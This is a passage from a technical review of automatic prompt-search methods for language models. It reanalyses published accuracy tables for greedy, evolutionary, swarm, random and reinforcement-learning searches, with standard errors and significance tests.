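On the pruned pool, the three algorithms' average scores are within 1.7 points of each other, but their scores on individual tasks often differ by much more. The difference between the best and worst algorithm is 10.6 points on QNLI, 6.6 on MNLI and 0.6 on QQP, and it averages 3.9 points over the eight tasks. The overall averages are closer because each algorithm does well on some tasks and badly on others. Greedy search, for example, has the best score on four tasks (SST-2, QNLI, MNLI and AG News) and the worst on three (RTE, SNLI and MRPC).

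Greedy search has the highest average over the eight tasks because of QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Greedy search scored 80.07% on QNLI, and swarm search scored 69.45%. Without QNLI, swarm search leads with an average of 73.81, followed by greedy search at 73.53 and evolutionary search at 72.96, all within 0.9 points of each other. Removing any other single task leaves greedy search in the lead.

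### When a search makes things worse

On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, greedy search scored 3.2 points below the template and evolutionary search scored 0.7 points below it. These results go against Zhou and colleagues' claim that ClaPS consistently improves on the template, though their appendix limits the claim to "almost all" tasks.

The mix of classes may explain part of the drop. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) reports that 68.4% of the 408 sentence pairs in MRPC's test set belong to the larger class. That class is "yes, they mean the same", so a model that always answers "yes" would get 279 pairs right. The template got 282 right, and greedy search got 269.

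The validation set, by contrast, holds 16 examples of each class. Suppose one prompt makes the model answer "yes" every time. It would score 50% on the validation set and 68.4% on the test set. Suppose another prompt makes the model answer correctly on 66% of the pairs in each class, so that it scores 66% on both sets. A search would rightly choose the second prompt, because it helps the model tell the classes apart, but test accuracy would be 2.4 points lower than with the first.

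For this reason, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the collection, reports F1 as well as accuracy for MRPC and QQP. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds. Zhou and colleagues report only accuracy, so their scores don't show whether the searched prompts made the model worse at MRPC or only less likely to answer "yes".

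### The order changes on the larger model

Zhou and colleagues ran each method on Flan-T5 large only once, because of the computing cost, and gave no results for swarm search.

| Task | Template alone | BDPL | RLPrompt | Evolutionary, whole vocabulary | Evolutionary, pruned pool | Greedy, pruned pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.32 | 92.43 | 92.55 | 92.73 | 93.03 | 94.27 |
| RTE | 84.12 | 84.12 | 84.55 | 85.05 | 86.12 | 86.28 |
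| SNLI | 76.50 | 78.05 | 85.57 | 84.27 | 84.08 | 84.75 |
| QNLI | 82.67 | 80.45 | 83.80 | 82.78 | 85.81 | 86.47 |
| MNLI | 70.68 | 75.32 | 80.85 | 79.26 | 81.81 | 77.82 |
| MRPC | 76.72 | 83.96 | 80.15 | 74.85 | 77.11 | 75.49 |
| QQP | 81.29 | 77.25 | 72.23 | 82.01 | 81.31 | 78.10 |
| AG News | 81.22 | 80.77 | 82.62 | 82.96 | 84.24 | 83.08 |
| Average | 80.69 | 81.54 | 82.79 | 82.99 | 84.19 | 83.28 |

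The RLPrompt average here was recalculated from its eight scores. Zhou and colleagues print 82.39, which would widen evolutionary search's lead over RLPrompt from 1.4 points to 1.8. To save time, they halved RLPrompt's training steps on this model, so more training might have raised its scores.

Evolutionary search now leads greedy search by 0.9 points overall, although each is more accurate on four tasks. Greedy search's lead on QNLI has shrunk from 9.6 points to 0.7. On MNLI, greedy search has gone from 6.6 points ahead to 4.0 points behind, and on QQP it has fallen to 3.2 points below the template.

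The gains from searching are smaller as well. Pruned evolutionary search adds 3.5 points to the template's average on the large model, compared with 6.1 on the base model. The template already scores 92% on SST-2, which leaves little to gain there, but evolutionary search of the whole vocabulary adds 7.8 points on SNLI and 8.6 on MNLI, almost nine tenths of its total gain over all eight tasks. These are also the tasks on which the two models have different templates, so model size may not be the reason.

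### The same question in nine languages

XNLI uses the same three-way question as MNLI in several languages. Zhou and colleagues report results for nine languages and leave out others in which every method scored little better than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

| Language | Base: template | Base: evolutionary | Base: greedy | Large: template | Large: evolutionary | Large: greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
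| Bulgarian | 33.97 | 36.16 | 34.57 | 43.87 | 45.13 | 44.63 |
| German | 35.47 | 39.56 | 41.64 | 55.17 | 62.29 | 57.74 |
| English | 41.20 | 54.14 | 54.77 | 69.84 | 81.15 | 77.11 |
| Spanish | 34.53 | 38.00 | 40.50 | 53.03 | 60.52 | 55.59 |
| French | 35.15 | 38.16 | 41.98 | 54.69 | 63.76 | 57.62 |
| Hindi | 33.33 | 33.99 | 34.61 | 33.81 | 35.03 | 34.61 |
| Russian | 33.85 | 37.46 | 37.01 | 48.96 | 50.62 | 47.84 |
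| Swahili | 33.37 | 33.71 | 35.95 | 36.87 | 37.56 | 36.81 |
| Turkish | 33.81 | 36.11 | 36.67 | 43.91 | 45.31 | 42.91 |
| Average | 34.96 | 38.59 | 39.74 | 48.91 | 53.49 | 50.54 |

On the base model, greedy search beats pruned evolutionary search by 1.2 points on average and is more accurate in seven of the nine languages. On the large model, it is less accurate in all nine and trails by 2.9 points. It also trails evolutionary search of the whole vocabulary, which averaged 52.30. RLPrompt, at 53.41, nearly ties with pruned evolutionary search.

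Nine losses out of nine are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because the languages contain translations of the same sentence pairs. A set of pairs that happens to suit one method can favour it in every language. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in many languages. Treating each problem and its translations as one cluster nearly doubled the standard error.

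The English results also cast doubt on greedy search's lead on MNLI. On the base model, greedy search beat evolutionary search by 6.6 points on MNLI but by only 0.6 on English XNLI, which uses the same kind of question and the same template. If greedy search were consistently better suited to this kind of task, its lead should have been similar on both.

### How precise are these scores?

A test set is a sample of the examples that a task could produce, and another sample would give a somewhat different accuracy. If a prompt's accuracy is *p* on *n* independent examples, the standard error is

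$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Greedy search answered 220 of the 277 RTE test examples correctly (79.4%). The standard error is 2.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 74.7% to 84.2%. The RTE scores of all three algorithms on the pruned pool fall within this interval, as do those of RLPrompt and the unpruned search.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that such intervals are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred examples. In its simulations with 100 examples, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which stays accurate on small samples. For greedy search on RTE, the Wilson interval runs from 74.3% to 83.8%, so the correction makes little difference for a test of this size.

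The next table compares the standard error of a single score with the differences between the three algorithms on Flan-T5 base. The example counts come from Hugging Face's *GLUE* page, which documents the collection containing these six tasks. The MNLI figure is for the part of the test whose genres match the training data.

| Task | Test examples | Standard error of one score | Best minus worst of the three algorithms |
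|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| MRPC | 408 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| QQP | 40,430 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The standard error of the difference between two scores depends on whether the prompts were tested on the same examples. If they were, some examples will be easy or hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends comparing scores example by example. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, did this for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. Two prompts on one model may agree more often than two models do, so the third column of the table may overstate the noise in a comparison of prompts. But comparing the best of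 three scores with the worst exaggerates the difference between algorithms, because the best will exceed the worst even when the algorithms are equally good.

By this yardstick, the choice of test examples cannot explain the differences on QNLI and MNLI, but it can easily explain the one on RTE. Evolutionary search's lead over greedy search there amounts to five examples. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe the standard check, McNemar's test, which looks only at examples that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 27 of these, about a tenth of the RTE test set, and evolutionary search wins them 16 to 11. The test statistic is

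$$\chi^2 = \frac{(16-11)^2}{16+11} \approx 0.93$$

This is well below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance. Evolutionary search would have to win 19 to 8, a lead of 4.0 points, to reach significance. The count of 27 is an assumption, since how often two prompts disagree cannot be calculated from published accuracies.

Card and colleagues had already found that the official test sets of MRPC (1,725 examples) and SST-2 (1,821 examples) were too small to detect typical improvements over the best models of 2020. Zhou and colleagues had less than a quarter as many examples for MRPC and less than half as many for SST-2. They were looking for larger differences, which partly makes up for the smaller samples.

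### Variation from run to run

A large test set measures one prompt's accuracy precisely, but another run of the search may find a different prompt. On MNLI, the standard error from the test examples is 0.5 points, while evolutionary search's results have a standard deviation of 3.1 points between seeds. Wang points out that repeating an experiment on one test set doesn't measure the error from the choice of test examples. On RTE, evolutionary search varied by only 0.56 points between seeds, but every seed was tested on the same 277 examples, so that figure leaves out this error.

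Greedy search has one run, so its variation is unknown. The algorithm is deterministic, but other labelled examples or another clustering could lead it to a different prompt. One way to judge its lead is to assume that it varies as much as evolutionary search does. If *s* is that standard deviation, the standard error of the difference between one run and an average of five is

$$SE = s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.1\,s$$

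Greedy search leads evolutionary search by 9.6 points on QNLI, where the standard error is 2.2 points, and by 6.6 points on MNLI, where it is 3.4. These leads are 4.3 and 1.9 standard errors, respectively. Because the variation between runs is estimated from only five runs, the usual threshold is 2.8 standard errors, so greedy search's lead is clear on QNLI but not on MNLI. Its leads on SST-2 and AG News are even smaller relative to the variation between runs.

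The same assumption gives a standard error of about 0.8 points for greedy search's 1.7-point lead in the eight-task average, so that lead is borderline significant even if these eight tasks are the only ones of interest. Swarm search's 0.6-point lead over evolutionary search could easily be due to chance, even with five runs of each.

### What the design leaves open

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the search strategy matters and that its effect is "largely task-dependent". The QNLI result on the base model supports this. For most other tasks, a real dependence on the task and noise would produce similar results, and distinguishing them would take several runs of greedy search with fresh labelled examples.

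The algorithms were compared at their chosen settings, with greedy search using about half as many queries as evolutionary search. The extra queries could explain evolutionary search's lead on the large model, but greedy search had the higher average on the base model despite its smaller budget.

Test accuracy also depends both on whether a search finds prompts with a high validation reward and on how well those prompts work on the test set. A problem with either could explain why evolutionary search scored lower on QNLI. Zhou and colleagues do not report the final validation rewards, which would show whether a better algorithm or more labelled data was needed.

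Finally, each model had one hand-written template per task. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reports the accuracy of FLAN, an earlier Google model with 137 billion parameters, averaged over several templates, with a spread of ±4.9 points on QNLI, ±6.2 on MNLI and ±7.9 on RTE. The smaller Flan-T5 models may react differently, but variation of this size would exceed most of the differences between the three algorithms, and ordinary error bars don't include it. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that, in tests graded by a language model, standard errors were 53% to 70% too small when they ignored factors such as prompt wording and the choice of grader. Ranking greedy, evolutionary and swarm search more reliably would require several templates for each task as well as several runs.

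## How much of the gain comes from simply trying many prompts?

Evolutionary search of the whole vocabulary raised Flan-T5 base's average accuracy by 4.2 points. Part of that gain may come from using earlier scores to choose new prompts, and part from scoring 3,840 prompts and keeping the best. Random search helps to separate the two because it also keeps the best of many prompts, but draws them at random. On text classification, it usually comes close to more elaborate methods.

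### The best of 160 random strings

*Strings from the Library of Babel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested random search on nine classification tasks and eight language models. The search tries strings placed after the text to be classified, where a person might write "Answer:". For example, given "This is a good movie. !@#?&", the model should continue with "positive". One solved example comes before each test example to show the model what an answer looks like.

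For each task, Lu and colleagues drew 160 strings of random tokens from the model's vocabulary, scored each on 64 labelled examples, and measured the best one on a separate test set. They compared this with OPRO, in which a language model reads earlier strings and their scores and writes new ones. OPRO also produced 160 strings, four in each of 40 steps. The table shows average accuracy over the nine tasks for seven of the models.

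| Model | "Answer:" | Random string, no selection | Best of 160 random strings | OPRO, 160 strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 50.5 | 46.9 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50.3 | 45.1 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.5 | 76.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8 | 60.7 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.0 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.0 | 61.0 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 80.3 |
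| Average | 65.3 | 60.6 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

The gain from random strings comes from selection. On all seven models, an unselected string did worse than "Answer:" and the best of 160 did better. Selection added 14 to 16 points on the four models trained only to continue text (15.4 on GPT-2 large), but only 2 to 6 on the three trained to follow instructions, which were less sensitive to the string.

OPRO beats random search by only 0.2 points on average. However, the test put OPRO at a disadvantage because each model had to write its own prompts. GPT-2 large writes poor instructions, and the original OPRO work used much stronger models to write them.

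Another pair of methods in the same experiment shows more directly whether feedback helps. In a simplified version of OPRO, the model reads three solved examples and a list of earlier strings with their scores, then writes a new string. In one of the random methods, the model reads only the solved examples before writing a string. On the six open models, the method with feedback averaged 71.0% and the one without it averaged 70.7%, a difference of about 0.3 points.

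The human baseline is also easy to beat. It is one generic word, "Answer:", used for all nine tasks. With it, GPT-2 large scored 9.5% on TREC, a task of sorting questions into six types, where guessing at random would score about 17%. Lu and colleagues' headline figure, a 12% relative improvement over human-written strings, is a gain of about six percentage points over this one word.

### A stronger opponent

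EvoPrompt, from Guo and colleagues, is a better test of what an algorithm can add, because its search starts from instructions written by people and uses GPT-3.5 to write new prompts. Lu and colleagues adopted its experimental settings and compared their random methods' average scores across seven tasks with EvoPrompt's published averages, using a 7B LLaMA model with Alpaca's instruction training.

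| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written instructions, two collections | 71.1 and 68.2 |
| EvoPrompt, differential evolution | 77.1 |
| EvoPrompt, genetic algorithm | 75.9 |
| Best random tokens | 73.7 |
| Best text that the model wrote with no input | 74.0 |
| Best text that the model wrote after reading three examples | 76.0 |

EvoPrompt's differential-evolution version beat the random methods by 1.1 to 3.4 points, while its genetic version roughly tied with the best of them. Most of the lead comes from one task, Subj, where the model decides whether a sentence is subjective. Differential evolution scored 77.6% on that task, while random tokens scored 62.6%. Without Subj, the best random method would beat differential evolution by 0.9 points.

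EvoPrompt also did better on SST-5, a task of rating film reviews on a five-step scale. It scored 48.2% and 49.4%, compared with 37.1% to 45.5% for the random methods. But one of the two collections of human instructions scored 48.6% without any search. Since EvoPrompt starts with human prompts, its advantage on SST-5 may come mostly from those prompts.

Guo and colleagues also ran the genetic version of the algorithm with parent prompts chosen at random, rather than favouring high-scoring ones. Accuracy on SST-5 fell from 49.9% to 48.7%, and the score on a text-simplification task fell by 0.1 points. The program still discarded the worst prompts after every round, so the test did not remove selection entirely.

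### Why a few draws go a long way

Suppose a fraction *q* of all strings beats the human one. The probability that *n* random draws all miss is

$$P(\text{no better string}) = (1-q)^n$$

If *q* is 40%, the probability that ten draws all miss is 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%. The experimenter can find an improvement without any insight into the task, as long as they have a way to recognise it.

Lu and colleagues write that a random string has on average a greater than 40% chance of beating the human-written one. That figure is based on only one dataset, AG News, and four models. The chance ranged from 13.9% on Llama 2 7B Chat to 70.6% on GPT-2 XL, depending on the model and on how the program generated the strings. At 13.9%, ten random strings would all fail to beat the human-written one 22% of the time.

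The 70.6% reflects the weakness of "Answer:" more than the strength of random strings. GPT-2 XL scored 46.5% on AG News with "Answer:" and 57.0% with an average random string. But "Answer:" beat the average random string on five of the other eight tasks, by as much as 32 points on SST-2.

Beating a weak baseline is easy, but how good will the winner be? If *F(v)* is the share of prompts that score *v* or less, the best of *n* independent draws scores *v* or less with probability

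$$P(\text{best of } n \le v) = F(v)^n$$

On average, the best of *n* randomly drawn prompts ranks in the top 1/(*n* + 1) of the pool. With 160 draws, that is the top 0.6%. *Show Your Work* (2019), which covers the related problem of choosing training settings by random search, recommends reporting the expected best score for every search budget up to the one used, because a single maximum doesn't show how much of the score is due to the size of the budget.

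The gain from trying more prompts shrinks quickly. If the prompts' accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 10 lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 160 about 2.7, and the best of 1,600 about 3.4. Going from 160 to 1,600 prompts thus adds only about 0.7 standard deviations. Random search therefore works well when good prompts are common. If only one prompt in a million is excellent, random search will almost never find it, and an algorithm that builds on partial successes could do better.

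Good strings seem to be common for AG News. Lu and colleagues list the strings that five methods found for Llama 2 7B, including "The new text is the following:", "00:57" and "Home Business New". The model classified 92.2% of the 64 labelled examples correctly with each of the five, so the first string quoted here, a sensible one written by OPRO, scored no higher than the others.

These formulas assume the experimenter can tell which prompt is best. Scores on 64 examples are too imprecise for that, so the winning prompt's score reflects both its quality and luck.

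### A string chosen for one task rarely suits another

Lu and colleagues took the best random-token string for each of the nine tasks on GPT-2 XL and tried it on the other eight. The strings averaged 72.1% on the tasks they were chosen for but about 53% on the others, which is below the 59.0% that "Answer:" scored. This suggests that random strings don't work by improving the model's reading in general.

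The string "cancell BlakesteamappsGr" got 85.9% on SST-2 but 43.8% on MR, although both tasks involve judging whether a film review is favourable. "Answer:" got 82.8% on MR. Lu and colleagues conclude that random strings transfer about as well as the human one, with averages of 59.4% and 59.0%. But 59.4% is the highest average among the nine strings, and it includes the task that the string was chosen for. The mean of the nine averages is 55.2%.

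Changing the solved example at the start of the input lowered accuracy less. For each of five examples on AG News, Lu and colleagues chose the string that worked best with it, then tested that string with the other four. Accuracy fell from 80.6% to 70.5% on average, still far above the 57.9% of an average random string and the 50.6% of "Answer:". Part of the string's benefit on AG News therefore did not depend on the particular example.

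In both tests, Lu and colleagues measured transfer on the small labelled sets they had used for selection. In the test across tasks, this inflates each string's score on the task it was selected for. It also inflates the strings' scores in the test with new demonstrations, where the 64 examples stayed the same.

*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with readable prompts unrelated to the task. A language model wrote 24 candidates, then three more rounds of 24 based on the best so far. OLMo 3, a 7B model, solved 89.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with the best prompt found for them, but 14.2% with the prompt chosen for medical exam questions. Prompts chosen on a mixture of seven benchmarks did much better across tasks. For OLMo 3, a single such prompt averaged 53.6%, compared with 57.8% for prompts chosen separately for each benchmark.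 A search selects prompts by their accuracy on its labelled examples, so if those examples all come from one task, it doesn't select for accuracy on others.

### Random prompts from a pruned pool

The best evidence for Flan-T5 base comes from the 100 prompts that Zhou and colleagues drew at random from the pruned pool on RTE. The median accuracy of these prompts was similar to RLPrompt's 78.5%, which is about five points above the accuracy with the template alone.

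A typical prompt made by randomly combining tokens from this pool did about as well as one that took RLPrompt thousands of training steps to find. However, the pruning used labelled examples, and scoring each token on its own is itself a search. The result also comes from a single task with a small test set.

On RTE, evolutionary search of the pruned pool beat RLPrompt by 2.7 points after trying 3,840 prompts. Zhou and colleagues' main results from 2023 don't show how well the best of 3,840 random prompts from the same pool would have done. They could have added this baseline quickly, since a search of that size took them little more than a minute on SST-2. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain any procedure would have found by trying the same number of prompts.

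### Replacing reinforcement learning with propose-and-select

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, ran the missing kind of control on newer methods, including StablePrompt. In StablePrompt, a language model reads a few solved examples and proposes prompts, and reinforcement learning trains the model to propose better ones. Chen turned off the learning and kept everything else the same. The model still proposed prompts from random examples, and the program still scored them and kept the best. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is an estimate of what the learning adds.

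Gemma 1.1 7B both wrote and used the prompts. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the difference.

| Tasks | With learning | Propose-and-select | Difference | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, GLUE and SuperGLUE | 76.7 | 77.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 to +2.0 |
| Classification, BIG-Bench | 57.6 | 57.2 | +0.4 | −0.7 to +1.6 |
| Text generation, BIG-Bench | 63.0 | 60.7 | +2.3 | +0.2 to +4.4 |
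| Inferring an instruction from examples | 48.7 | 44.3 | +4.4 | +0.2 to +8.7 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 55.9 | 54.1 | +1.8 | +1.0 to +2.7 |

On classification, propose-and-select came within half a point of reinforcement learning. The interval for that difference allows a gap of two points either way, which is larger than the gap between greedy and evolutionary search on Flan-T5 base. On MMLU and the two remaining groups, reinforcement learning had a small but clear advantage. More tries could make up some of that difference. When Chen ran propose-and-select for 100 rounds instead of 30 on the instruction-inference tasks, its score rose to 48.6.

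On the GLUE and SuperGLUE classification tasks, propose-and-select cost $1.93 per run, about a third of the $5.96 for reinforcement learning. Its runs took longer, 4.8 hours compared with 4.0, but without the learning step they fitted on a graphics card that rents for about a quarter of the price. On the instruction-inference tasks, the 100 rounds that propose-and-select needed to catch up took 14.7 hours, compared with 6.7 for reinforcement learning.

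Chen also compared propose-and-select with GEPA, which has a language model read a record of what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. With GPT-4.1 mini, both methods averaged 61.1 over six benchmarks, up from 50.2 with the original prompts. Propose-and-select used an average of 1,761 rollouts per benchmark, while GEPA used 3,936. On individual tasks, GEPA led by 6.0 points on HotpotQA, where the system has to combine facts from several documents, and by 4.7 on a set of mathematics problems. Propose-and-select led on checking claims against documents, protecting private information and following precise instructions.

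The tie also depends on how many rollouts propose-and-select was given on the claim-checking benchmark. It first scored 45.7 with 620 rollouts. Chen judged this too few and instead used a run with 7,068, about as many as GEPA had. That run scored 54.7. With the earlier score, propose-and-select's average would have been 59.6, or 1.5 points behind GEPA. These are mostly single runs, so a gap of that size would not be strong evidence of a difference either, and Chen does not claim a ranking.

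### What a better algorithm has to beat

The fair test of a prompt-search algorithm is how much accuracy it adds over random search with the same candidate pool, labelled examples and number of queries. By that measure, the evidence for most algorithms is weaker than their reported gains suggest. OPRO gained an average of 6.1 points over the prompt "Answer:" but only 0.2 over random strings. StablePrompt's learning added no measurable accuracy on classification, but it added two to four points on some harder tasks.

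Research on searching for computer programs has found similar results. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve and plain random sampling $20 each to improve bounds on nine mathematical problems. Random sampling did as well or better on four, and a version that shows the model some of its earlier working programs did so on six. On one problem, every method lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. Restating this problem therefore improved the bound about twenty times as much as the original search had, whichever method was used.

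The same can happen with prompts. *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that rewrite the instruction with methods that choose which solved examples to include. With Google's PaLM 2 and a limit of 32 evaluated prompts, a random search over solved examples that left the instruction as "Let's think step by step." beat elaborate instruction optimisers that used random examples. As with pruning for Flan-T5 base, a simple search of a good pool beat a more sophisticated search of a poorer one.

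Random choice can also replace one part of an algorithm. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) compared using a trained selector to choose candidate prompts with choosing them at random. Each method won five of ten comparisons. On a Qwen model, random choice averaged 45.2, close to the trained selector's 45.7 and above GEPA's 43.0, although the methods' total costs differed. Only the choice among candidates was random, since a language model had produced them by revising prompts based on their mistakes.

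The number of tries can reverse the ranking of search methods. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary program-search strategies from 40 seeds each. On a task that plans data transfers between cloud regions, EvoX ranked last when judged on one run but first when judged on the best of 40. A method whose results vary widely gains more from repetition than a steady one, so which algorithm is better may depend on how many runs someone can do.

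The best of many prompts will appear to improve on the original even if none of them does. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, calculated how large that apparent gain should be. They resampled the test examples many times, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that no prompt had a real advantage, and recorded the largest remaining gain in each resample. On a test of detecting toxic comments, they compared 36 prompts, 25 from optimisers and 11 simple edits, by accuracy on the group of comments where the model did worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that chance alone would have given the best of 36. On another task, the best prompt gained more than chance would produce.

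In Lu and colleagues' GSM8K test with Mistral 7B, the best of 160 random strings scored 47.3%, compared with 38.3% for "Let's think step by step" and 37.8% for an average random string. The scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 questions per run, and the program seems to have chosen the best string on the same questions used to score it. If all 160 strings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still beat the average by about 16 points. Errors on shared questions overlap, so the real figure is smaller, but the 9.5-point gain over the average string could easily be luck.

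## Do comparisons on newer and larger models agree?

Prompt search can raise accuracy in these comparisons, but the best algorithm differs between studies. GEPA was the best of six optimisers for four of the eight models in one 2026 study, but for none of the seven models in another. The newer work also shows that a search can easily leave a small model less accurate than it was with the starting prompt.

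### More algorithms on older models

In *Plum*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2024) gave six search algorithms the same moves to isolate the effect of the algorithm: deleting, adding, swapping and paraphrasing phrases in a hand-written instruction. Greedy hill climbing keeps a change only if it raises the score. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse prompt, but less often as the search goes on. Tabu search does not return to recent prompts. Harmony search builds each new prompt from segments of the best earlier ones. The other two were genetic algorithms, one with crossover and one without.

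With GPT-2 large and a limit of 45 minutes, the six algorithms averaged between 53.2% and 55.0% on eight two-class tasks, little better than guessing. On OpenAI's GPT-3 babbage, with at most 8,000 calls to the model, harmony search reached 59.8%, the genetic algorithm with crossover 57.8% and hill climbing 55.2%. Most of these gaps are hard to interpret, because simulated annealing scored 56.9% under the limit but only 54.9% with 13,900 calls, so a difference of two points can easily be noise. Harmony search's lead was the only one that appeared in all three comparisons.

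Greedy steps did better in a search that uses the model's gradients. *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations* (Wang, Wang and Shang, 2025) builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries a batch of single swaps and keeps the best. The paper's version, SGCG, also keeps a table of token probabilities for each position to carry over information from earlier gradients. It accepts a change only if the resulting loss is lower than those of recent attempts.

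Over six classification tasks, SGCG averaged 81.8% on GPT-2 large, compared with 80.7% for GCG. On OPT-350M, a smaller model from Meta, both averaged about 79.4%. The greedy rule mattered more than the table. Removing the rule lowered SGCG's average on four sentiment tasks from 82.1% to 74.9%, although accuracy on one of them, IMDB film reviews, rose by 2.5 points. Lengthening the prompt from 5 to 20 tokens raised OPT-350M's average from 74.1% to 79.4%, but more than half of that increase came from a single task with 14 classes. Flan-T5 base did no better with 10 tokens than with 5.

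Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, also favours greedy acceptance, but the experiments optimise classification rules and training settings, not prompts. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed each change after reading a report of the current errors. On rules for diagnosing breast cancer, greedy acceptance averaged 95.9% over three runs and simulated annealing averaged 94.1%, a difference of about two of the 114 test cases. Li argues that a knowledgeable proposer suggests only sensible changes, so the search meets few local optima that a more complex acceptance rule would help it escape. The same could hold for prompts written by a strong model, but these experiments don't test that.

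Swarm search has had fewer tests. On film reviews, Shriyan and colleagues reported 91.5% accuracy for particle swarm and 92.2% for grey wolf optimisation, compared with about 90.1% for each version of EvoPrompt and 88.8% for hand-written prompts. EvoPrompt led by more than a point on text simplification.

### Searches that make small models worse

The studies so far started from short or empty prompts, which a search could hardly make worse. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (Hazman, Pham and colleagues, 2025) started from long, carefully written prompts with five solved examples. The tasks were questions about medical research, hate-speech detection and two kinds of financial question.

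The method evolves lists of edits instead of prompts. It divides the prompt into sections, such as the task description and the output format, and a formal grammar ensures that every list of edits can run. An edit might swap two phrases, delete a sentence or ask the model to paraphrase a passage. After the evolutionary search, a local search varies where one edit applies and keeps the best result.

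They compared this method with OPRO, RLPrompt and PromptWizard, which uses a language model to criticise and rewrite the prompt and its examples. The table gives average scores over the four tasks.

| Model | Starting prompt | Grammar-guided, with local search | PromptWizard | OPRO | RLPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.4 | 56.7 | 39.0 | 35.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.3 | 54.8 | 42.2 | 24.3 | 14.7 |
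| Gemma 2 9B | 60.9 | 60.9 | 35.5 | 30.2 | 47.5 |
| Cases worse than the start | | 1 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Many of the failures came from crude errors in the prompts. On the hate speech task, OPRO replaced the two permitted labels with "Positive" and "Negative", and Gemma 2 scored zero because none of its answers were valid. PromptWizard copied a training question about cheese sales into the instructions for Llama 3.2, which then responded to that question every time.

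The competing methods were at some disadvantage. To equalise costs, Hazman and colleagues limited OPRO and RLPrompt to ten training examples per step, and they acknowledge that RLPrompt may have had too few steps. The small models also had to write their own prompts for OPRO, and PromptWizard's developers advise against using it with models under 70 billion parameters. With Qwen2.5 32B, OPRO improved scores on three of the four tasks and raised the average from 58.4 to 69.6.

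However, using a strong model to write the prompts does not solve the problem by itself. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write GEPA's prompts in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, the most informative recent comparison on small models. The small model had to send each query to law, finance or healthcare, or reject it as unsafe or off-topic. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on valid queries and accuracy on queries the model should reject, so a model that rejects everything scores zero.

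The tests covered a fixed prompt, a differently formatted prompt from the software library DSPy, a random search over sets of solved examples, and GEPA starting from the prompt the random search found.

| Model | Fixed prompt | DSPy format, no examples | Random search over examples | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 60.4 | 20.2 | **67.8** | 48.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | **90.6** | 80.6 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
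| Qwen3.5 4B | **93.0** | 92.5 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B (5B) | 93.8 | 89.7 | **94.2** | 89.9 |
| Granite 4 Tiny (7B) | 54.3 | **83.1** | 78.7 | 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8 | 78.0 | **90.9** | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 94.6 | 93.6 | **95.7** | 95.6 |
| Average | 81.2 | 76.8 | 84.3 | 81.7 |

GEPA scored below the fixed prompt on four of the seven models and below its own starting point on five. It used only 30 validation examples to choose among prompts, so a worse prompt could easily look better. The random search had the best average, although it tried only four sets of examples. Each result comes from a single run, but many of the differences are much larger than those between algorithms on Flan-T5.

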